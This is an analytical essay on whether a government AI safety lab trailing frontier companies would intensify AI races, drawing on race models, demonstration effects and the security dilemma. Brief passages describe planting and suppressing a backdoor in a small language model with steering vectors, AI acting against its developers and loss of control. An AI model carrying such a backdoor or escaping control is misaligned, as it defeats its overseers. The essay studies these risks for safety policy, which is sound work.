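A government that starts with a modest lag can decide to shorten it. In the middle case above, cutting the lag from 18 months to three takes about 11 times as much compute for the final run. That increase is large for a laboratory but small relative to a government's budget, and by then the lab would already have the staff and the data center. Hammond never meant his project to trail, since he wanted models beyond what companies find economical. Abecassis and colleagues proposed that mid-sized countries pool their resources to "reach and then track or even surpass" the frontier.

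Companies that fall behind face commercial pressure that governments do not. Leicht saw no business case for having the second-best model, and pointed out that xAI was renting its computing power to Anthropic. A state that treats a model as a strategic asset can keep paying for it regardless of the return.

The lab would also compete for chips, and it is hard to tell whether this would slow the leading developers or speed them up. While chips are scarce, every chip the lab buys is one that a leading developer does not get, which might slow the leaders slightly. But higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, and a government may also pay for power plants and data centers that would not otherwise exist. If the project later fails, its computing power could end up with the leaders, as xAI's has.

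Abecassis and colleagues counted 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, and hoped to "call home" many of them. Each researcher the new lab hired from a leading company would slow that company a little and shorten the lab's own lag.

### Having a model and training a stronger one

A new competitor may also make companies hurry, and an extra lab brings an extra model that could go wrong. Two November 2026 papers by the economist Li Gan offer a way to think about both risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about one lab that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is about three such labs in competition.

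Both models separate two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model in use, which gives it repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions or to help someone who misuses it. This danger grows with every month of use. Step hazard comes from the training itself, because a stronger model may behave in ways that nobody has seen before. It grows with every gain in capability, whether the gain takes a month or a year. Safety research reduces both. The danger at any moment is

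(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A lab that slows down spends more months exposed to state hazard at each level of capability and takes the same number of steps. It also arrives at each level with more safety knowledge, and that is what can make delay worthwhile.

Gan took several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The models cover a "takeoff period", from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, though Gan also reports results for 25%. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and the rest into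 serving customers. Gan calls the result a scenario, not an estimate of the risk. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the racing it is meant to explain.

Neither paper includes a state lab that trails the others, but their assumptions suggest that the direct danger from such a lab is small. In the model, three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability scale, which the leaders cross in the last three months. A lab three months behind would be halfway up the scale when the leaders finished. If the danger ends when the leaders finish, as Gan assumes, the lab would have faced about a quarter of the danger each leader faced. It would also face less state hazard than a company if it kept its model away from customers.

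The indirect effect could be larger. In the model, a company that speeds up improves its chance at the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger, since a catastrophe would hit all the labs. Three racing labs therefore finish in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule on research. Gan finds that adding labs makes each one race harder, because each bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. This holds if the total danger at a given level of research effort does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

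A government safety lab joins the AI race only if it seeks what the companies are competing for. A lab that sells nothing takes no customers from them, so their reasons to hurry stay much the same. The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would compete with them, since it is meant to supply industries that need reliable AI. Companies may find it hard to tell whether a lab is a competitor, especially if the state can later change the lab's purpose.

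The papers also show that a lab achieves little by holding back alone. When one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and a trailing lab that was never in the race has even less influence on them. In an idealized version of open source, where every lab publishes its capability findings at once, no lab can get ahead and all slow to the coordinated pace. A public lab could not bring this about by publishing its own findings, because the leaders would still keep theirs secret.

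A trailing lab would contribute safety knowledge. In the model, raising the safety share to 25% of compute at every lab cuts the probability of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 53.6%, and coordinating on speed cuts it to 4.1%. Gan also finds that labs should do safety research early, since knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. That favors a lab that starts now on weaker models over one that first spends years trying to catch up. But the calculations assume that a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge however strong the available models are. If researchers learn much more from stronger models, as supporters of a public frontier model believe, trailing is a bigger disadvantage than the papers suggest.

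### Do findings carry over to stronger models?

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Martian. It proposes that developers release a small "analog" of every frontier model, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights, for outside scientists to study. It estimates that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost less than $100,000. The proposal depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones.

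One experiment they cite, led by a co-author of the proposal, used steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in some direction. The researchers planted a backdoor in a model with about half a billion weights, so that a trigger made it misbehave, and then found a vector that suppressed the misbehavior. They trained a small network to translate this vector for use in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%, about as low as with vectors made directly for those models. In a second experiment, by a different team, vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion.

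Upadhyay and colleagues expect their findings to hold at 70 billion or 700 billion weights, but their steering experiments stop at 8 billion. They test whether researchers can move a known fix between models that share a problem, whereas a lab that trails the frontier worries that stronger models will have problems its own model is too weak to show. Christiano found that safety methods can also need much larger models than researchers expect.

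Results from much larger models are mixed. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to simulate people supervising a system smarter than themselves. Upadhyay and colleagues report that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its normal performance. OpenAI itself reported a more modest result, close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which is well above the supervisor but below what GPT-4 can do. The methods Anthropic's research agents found also carried over, but only to models a few times larger.

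In these cases, researchers found out whether a method still worked on the stronger model by testing it there. A lab nine months behind the frontier would have to test each of its findings the same way, so it would still need the companies to let it test their newest models.

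## Does showing what a model can do speed up everyone else?

A lab can keep its weights, code and training methods secret and still help its rivals, because they can see what its model does. This is called a demonstration effect. Suppose a project would cost $1 billion and be worth $3 billion if it worked. At a 20% chance of success, its expected value is $600 million, so a sensible manager turns it down. Once another developer has succeeded, the chance may be 80%, which raises the expected value to $2.4 billion. The manager can also point to the rival's success when asking investors or a finance ministry for money.

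A success also leaves others with fewer possibilities to consider. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that in 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb could fit in an airplane.

### Four demonstrations

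| Demonstration | Follower | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 6, 1945 | First Soviet test, August 29, 1949 | 4 years |
| Sputnik 1, October 4, 1957 | Explorer 1 (United States), January 31, 1958 | 119 days |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 20, 2025 | 130 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 14, 2026 | 129 days |

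The Soviet atomic bomb project began on a small scale in 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a far larger effort. The Manhattan Project and Hiroshima therefore explain the project's size better than its existence, although Mateusz treats them as the cause of the Soviet bomb in an essay on AI races.

Soviet scientists had technical information as well as the demonstration. On August 12, 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the American project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It described how to separate uranium-235 and make plutonium in reactors, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet spies had already supplied that design, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Beria let only a few scientists see the spies' reports, so the Smyth Report,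 which appeared in Russian in early 1946, was most useful to the many engineers without access to them. Even with this help, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, partly because it was short of uranium. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years with no demonstration to follow.

Sputnik is a better example of a demonstration that passed on no technique. The satellite sent out radio beeps, which taught American engineers nothing about building rockets. They needed little help, because the United States had announced its own satellite program in 1955 and President Eisenhower had chosen not to hurry it. He sped it up after Sputnik. A Navy rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957, and an Army team succeeded in January with a rocket it had mostly developed before Sputnik. Sputnik had a larger effect on spending. Congress created NASA in 1958, and by 1964–66 the agency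 was receiving over 4% of the federal budget.

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users but published charts showing that its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Competitors could see from the charts which approach to pursue. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and the full R1 two months after that. But DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the answers of OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek denied copying their reasoning. Because DeepSeek had this earlier work and may have trained on OpenAI's answers, it is hard to tell how much o1's demonstration sped it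 up. The effect of publishing a method is much clearer. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, and within a week a team at Berkeley had reproduced the basic result on a simple number game for about $30.

### Mythos and its followers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described it as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic kept the model from the public and shared it with a group of large companies for defensive work. Rivals could read about its abilities but not train on its answers.

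OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found the model to be among the strongest it had tested at hacking, and the second to complete one of its long simulated attacks. A few weeks is too short to plan and train such a model in response, so OpenAI was almost certainly developing it already.

Z.ai is a more plausible imitator. In June its cofounder, Jie Tang, predicted that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Z.ai's figures showed a wider gap with Mythos 5, the successor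 to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

In its description of *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes the whole improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and calls the hacking ability "emergent". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model for hacking. If Axios is right, Mythos may have shown Z.ai where to direct its training. But AISI had already put open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, and NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, which is roughly where it would have been if Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos.

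How much a demonstration sped up a follower depends on how much later the follower would have succeeded without it, and we can't tell that from the dates for any of the three short gaps. A follower that needs only four months was probably close already.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Competitors also learn from demonstrations where they stand relative to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how this knowledge affects teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

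Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

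Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone, for three levels of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
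| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both teams' capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, where a team's safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. The other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. Undercutting gives the higher payoff whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader never chooses more safety than that. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

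A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. The winner is weak only if both teams are, and doubling *µ* cuts the chance of that to a quarter, while cutting the chance that the two teams are close only by about half. This is why the second row of the table favors secrecy so strongly. In the third row, capability matters less and losing matters less to the teams, and a weak team is then safer if it can see that it is behind.

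Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this model but added luck. In their version, two states compete, and the one with the higher score only has a better chance of winning. With scores *k₁* and *k₂*, the first state wins with probability

exp(*m* × *k₁*) / (exp(*m* × *k₁*) + exp(*m* × *k₂*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If the first state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins about 65% of the time at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

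In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even states that know they are evenly matched take more care. When knowledge is private, weak states keep taking risks because they cannot see how far behind they are, and they sometimes win by luck. In both papers, the safest case is when nobody knows even their own capability, but a developer that tests its models will learn something about its own.

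The Cold War offers some support for the idea that secrecy can be dangerous. In the late 1950s the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and it built its own quickly to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four missiles to its 40. South Africa, however, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its neighbors.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a field is new and high when developers are refining something they already know how to build. Frontier AI in 2026 looks closer to the second case, since companies expect more computing power to produce better models. If so, news that two developers are evenly matched is more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

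Both models treat capabilities as fixed and competitors as already racing, so neither includes a demonstration's effect on funding or on the decision to enter the race. The newer *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms respond to each other's progress, which they see after a delay between a model's completion and its release.

### What a government lab would reveal

A government lab that trails the companies would reveal little about what is possible, because the companies have already shown it. Publishing its scores would mainly show how close the state had come to matching them. Rivals would have more to learn from a lab like the one Hammond wanted, which would find new capabilities years before the companies, because its results would be the first evidence that those capabilities were within reach.

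If the lab also tried to win, it would increase the danger in a second way, by adding a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% when everyone's capabilities are public.

A state's announcement can prompt rivals to act even if the state has nothing to demonstrate. In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from then, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. American companies seeking contracts and lighter regulation had also promoted the idea of a race, so the plan was not the only cause. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and its safer sibling, Fable.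 In *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, Thorbecke quotes a French presidential candidate and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on the need to depend less on others.

Governments have also reacted to company launches. Within days of R1's release, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). After the Mythos announcement, a representative of a Chinese research institute asked Anthropic to give Beijing access, and the company refused, according to Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026).

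No case separates the effect of who makes an announcement from the effect of what is in it. A product is probably better evidence of what is possible than a state's announcement, because outsiders can test it. A state's announcement probably does more to free up public money in other countries, because officials there can ask their government to match a rival's budget. Rivals may also read it as a sign of hostile intent. Mateusz argues that if the United States declared a Manhattan Project for AI, it could start the race it meant to win, because he found little evidence in early 2025 that China was pursuing the kind of system the project would build.

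### Warning without advertising

A safety lab that finds a dangerous capability has a reason to tell people, because they cannot prepare for a threat they have not heard of. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI warned that the model could exploit poorly defended systems and that more models like it were likely to follow. The institute advised organizations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep logs. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the warning or the advice that Anthropic had not already announced.

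People were more suspicious of Anthropic's own warning because the company sells the model it was warning about. A Chinese article that ChinaTalk translated imagined Anthropic's chief executive describing the threat and then charging for protection. A government lab with nothing to sell would be easier to believe, so its warning about an unreleased model would give rivals better evidence that the capability was real.

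Withholding the model can also motivate rivals to build their own. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who says he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI cheaply to everyone and feels he has no choice but to join the race.

The lab can make its reports less helpful to followers by leaving out the most useful details. It can report that a model can break into a certain kind of system without saying which training produced the skill, or delay the report until the makers of the vulnerable software have fixed the software. But a vague warning is easier to ignore, and a test result that convinces a skeptical minister will also convince a rival's engineers that the skill is achievable.

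The Mythos case is evidence for warning people about a model's abilities. GPT-5.5 would have revealed similar abilities within weeks, so silence would have delayed others only briefly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, after a two-week delay for safety work, so defenders had more than four months' notice before anyone could download a model nearly as strong as Mythos. Secrecy also makes public debate about the risks harder, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

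The case for publishing is weaker when the lab is far ahead of everyone else, or when describing a danger, such as a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards, would show others how to produce it. The lab would do better to first tell the developers who can fix the problem, and tell the public once they have fixed it.

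## How would rival states read the lab's training runs?

A government can say that its lab exists to make AI safer, but rival states will also see it buying advanced chips, hiring engineers who know how to train frontier models and keeping visitors out. If they take the lab for a weapons program, they may start or expand their own. The lab would then have made AI more dangerous even if it never discovered or leaked anything.

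### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country, where a homeowner can put bars on her windows without alarming her neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid a foreign coast, stop a rival's trade and cut off its colonies. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that Germany had nothing to fear because a naval victory would not bring the British any nearer to Berlin. But German leaders knew that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

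This can happen even if nobody wants a war. Jervis used Rousseau's parable of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter most wants the stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry, so a hunter who suspects that somebody will leave does better to leave too. States have an extra reason for suspicion, because leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors.

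A safety lab helps its government guard against advanced models by studying how they might deceive people or break into computer networks. But to learn this from its own model, the lab has to train one that can do these things.

### When attack and defense look alike

Jervis thought the dilemma was much worse in some circumstances than in others, depending on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether the weapons a state needs for defense differ from those it would need for an attack. These two factors together give four cases.

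| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive weapons also suit an attack** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | Milder dilemma. States can often arm enough to feel safe without threatening one another. Most of history comes closest to this. |
| **Defensive weapons are different** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can arm for defense and watch for neighbors who do not. | Doubly safe. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

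Rival states would struggle to tell the lab's work from a military program, because both need the same chips, engineers and training runs, and the lab's model could serve either purpose. Jervis's discussion of submarines shows how research can cause this confusion. During the Cold War, each superpower kept some missiles on submarines that the other could not easily find. These missiles could destroy cities in retaliation but were of little use against the other side's submarines, so either side could build more of them without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. A government that wanted to strike first and escape retaliation needed anti-submarine weapons, which a rival could recognize as a threat.

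Even a peaceful government had a reason to study anti-submarine warfare, because it needed to know whether its own submarines were safe. Jervis expected such a government to find it hard to believe that anyone felt threatened, because it knew it would never attack. A lab that studies the danger of AI hacking by training a model to break into networks is in much the same position, as are biodefense laboratories that work with dangerous germs.

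Experts disagree about whether AI favors attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, some analysts fear that AI will help attackers create biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defense. A nuclear state could then lose its ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard for even a superintelligent system to overcome.

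The answer matters less for a lab that stays nine months behind the companies, since its model would add little to what anyone could already download. Its training runs would fall in the milder case at the top right. A lab like the one Hammond wanted, whose model could do things no other model could, would fall in the most dangerous case if attack has the advantage.

In the milder case, Jervis thought, the amount a state spends on arms gives others important evidence about its aims, though a state may spend heavily only because it is afraid. A state that keeps fewer arms than its opponent shows that it cannot or does not want to attack for now. A government could send a similar signal by keeping its lab behind the frontier. Montgomery (2006) was less hopeful, arguing in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defense has the advantage, all states have reason to choose defensive arms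 whatever their motives, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to prove its intentions.

### What a rival learns from a large, secret run

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much a rival should read into a training run. Suppose a foreign intelligence service puts the chance that the lab is really a military program at 20%. It then detects a large training run that the lab's government refuses to discuss. The service thinks that 90% of military programs would carry out such a run. It also thinks that 80% of genuine safety labs with a frontier model would, because they need large runs for their research and have to protect the weights from thieves. Its new estimate is

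(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 22%

The table repeats the calculation with other numbers, keeping the 90% for military programs.

| Share of safety labs that would carry out such a run | Rival starts at 5% | Rival starts at 20% | Rival starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 22% | 53% |
| 50% | 9% | 31% | 64% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. If nearly every safety lab would train this way, the run barely changes what the rival believes. A large secret run looks suspicious only if safety labs rarely need one. The lab's government would therefore want other states to accept that safety research requires such runs, but some of its own scientists may disagree, since much safety work needs only older models.

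A rival would learn more from seeing the lab do something a military program probably wouldn't. Suppose half of safety labs would be content to train models 18 months behind the frontier, but only 10% of military programs would. A rival that sees the lab doing this should lower its estimate of the chance that the lab is a military program from 20% to about 5%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about what outsiders can tell. They argue that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would look very different from civilian AI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of their argument, lists signs that intelligence agencies could look for: dedicated computing clusters, heavy power use and the movements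 of leading researchers. These signs would help states enforce an agreement not to build superintelligence. But a safety lab that trained at the frontier would produce the same signs, so agencies that became better at spotting superintelligence projects would be more likely to mistake the lab for one.

### Planning for the worst

Governments also consider what they would lose by guessing wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs behind the usual argument for racing. Two states each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

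Katzke and Futerman dispute that ranking. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks provoking a war, losing control of its AI and destroying its own democracy. Both states would therefore rather hold back together, like the hunters in a stag hunt, and each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma.

Swapping the two highest payoffs turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the other state is racing. The rival expects 4 × (1 − *p*) from holding back and 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* from racing, so it does better to hold back as long as *p* is below one third. A rival whose estimate rises from 20% to 22% when it detects the run would still hold back. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold has no significance.)

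If the rival instead sees falling behind as a threat to its survival, the 0 becomes −10 and the threshold drops to about 8%, so the rival races whether its estimate is 20% or 22%. In both cases, the run doesn't change the rival's choice, which depends on how badly it would suffer by wrongly holding back. The run would matter only to a rival whose estimate was already close to the threshold. For example, a rival that started at 5% and thought that only half of safety labs would train this way would raise its estimate to 9% and join the race.

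Jervis also thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor revealed its intentions, because the sea protected it. Austria, which had strong powers on all sides, instead claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' politics. Americans later had a similar disagreement over whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "the super". Opponents of a crash program thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." A government that believed a foreign AI could disarm it would be in Austria's position.

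Rivals must also allow for changes of purpose. Suppose a rival is 95% sure that the lab is a genuine safety project today, but sees a 20% chance that a later government will turn a genuine project to military use. The rival's estimate that the lab is or will become military is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. Complete proof that the project is genuine today would lower this only to 20%. Jervis made the same point about American plans for limited nuclear strikes in the 1970s. Soviet leaders might trust the government in office but had no guarantee that a later one would not use the new weapons to expand.

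### The case that a national project would alarm rivals

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that anyone who wants the United States to race to superintelligence has to make. The first is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, it must come suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. It must also undermine nuclear retaliation, which protects nuclear states from one another.

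On these assumptions, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own survival and would have to stop it before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think that either country might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, did not know about the project or believed they could win the race themselves. A project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide.

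Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the same threat of attack can keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage it. Those rivals might spoil a training run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb a data center. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this to nuclear deterrence and say that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they propose making clear in advance how states would respond to each provocation, building data centers far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

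People have considered preventive attacks on rising powers before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it could grow stronger. In the early 1960s, the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which Washington takes increasing control of domestic AI development, tries to hold other countries back and may seek overwhelming military superiority. Barnett and Scher expect this to alarm other nations, which could see it as a Manhattan Project for AI. The project's leaders might even call it that. China might respond by joining the race or threatening sabotage. Another possible failure they list is Russia threatening nuclear war if the United States attempts an intelligence explosion, in which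 AI systems rapidly design better versions of themselves.

Barnett and Scher are less confident than Hendrycks and colleagues that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. The threat would work only if AI projects were secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists but open enough for rival states to see one another's progress and interfere. A safety lab that guarded its weights well would be harder to watch and sabotage, so a rival that relied on doing both might find it more alarming.

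These are forecasts, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons for doubt. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government would be more likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

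### A lab that does not seek a lead

Much of this argument does not apply to a lab that trails the companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as AI work driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI before others, and a trailing lab does not have that aim. Its models would give its government no decisive advantage for a rival to prevent. Sabotaging its training run would delay a model that the rival could probably match already, and would risk a conflict with the state that owns the lab.

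Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why states might sabotage a foreign AI project. A state that controlled a very powerful AI would threaten the others, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. A lab's peaceful purpose answers only the first fear, so the second is harder to dismiss. The danger of an accident would be small, because the lab's models would usually be weaker than ones companies had already put to use. But Hammond wanted a government to deliberately train models to misbehave, and even neighbors that trusted the lab's motives could reasonably ask how it would contain them.

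The lab could also change course, and a state that already had the engineers and a data center could reach the frontier faster than one starting from nothing. Barnett and Scher also apply their questions about a national project to weaker forms of government involvement, which might differ in who leads them and whether they aim for military dominance. Rivals can often find out who leads a lab, but its aims are harder to check.

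Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think a government can reduce alarm and lower the risk of conflict by presenting AGI development as a peaceful scientific effort. They warn that the Manhattan Project analogy could spark a militarized race with China, and recommend modeling the effort on the Apollo moon program, which was public, civilian and useful to many industries.

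A safety lab could follow this advice more convincingly than the program Chessen and Martell have in mind, which is meant to secure American leadership in AI. Apollo is also an awkward example of a program that calms rivals, because it was part of the American response to Soviet successes in space. Barnett and Scher group it with the Manhattan Project as an attempt to gain or display dominance over other nations.

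The lab's nationality would matter too. Britain has far less computing power than the United States and no leading British-owned AI developer (Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet), so a rival would find it hard to imagine a British lab giving Britain a decisive advantage. The same lab in the United States could draw on American companies' models, chips and staff, and a rival would have to consider what it could do with that help as well as what it was already doing.

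### Would one more program make a difference?

Rivals already respond to what private companies do. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that a leader's progress speeds up its competitors, though DeepSeek's earlier work on the method weakens the example. A rival that worries about American AI has far larger projects to watch than a safety lab. A lab three months behind the frontier would spend perhaps $670 million on its training run. That is less than 1% of the $100 billion to $500 billion that AI Frontiers reports investors have promised to Stargate, a private venture to build American data centers.

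Rival states would consider the lab's motives as well as its spending. A company has an obvious innocent reason for a large training run, because customers will pay to use the model. A government lab with nothing to sell depends on other states believing its account of the research. If the state took control of the companies' work, as in Barnett and Scher's National Project, foreign governments would also lose whatever reassurance they drew from commercial motives.

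How much reassurance rival states now draw from the separation between American AI companies and the government is uncertain. President Trump announced his support for Stargate the day after he took office in 2025. His administration later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson quote Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". A Chinese official who still distinguishes the companies from the government would learn more from a government lab's training runs than one who already regards the companies as instruments of the state.

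Arbel and Tokson think that talk of an AI race can start one, because each country takes the other's extra investment as a sign of hostility and invests more in response. A safety lab could add to this if its government justified the budget by pointing to China. Arbel and Tokson also expect any lead in AI to be short, because rivals quickly copy methods, hire away researchers and train on one another's models. That makes the situation less dangerous, because a government that expects to catch up loses little by being behind for a while and can wait to see what a foreign lab does, as Britain could after the Napoleonic Wars. A lead might last if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would happen.

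### Races against opponents who were not racing

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge action, and Roosevelt approved a full program in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable effort. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago that December, six months after Germany's decision.

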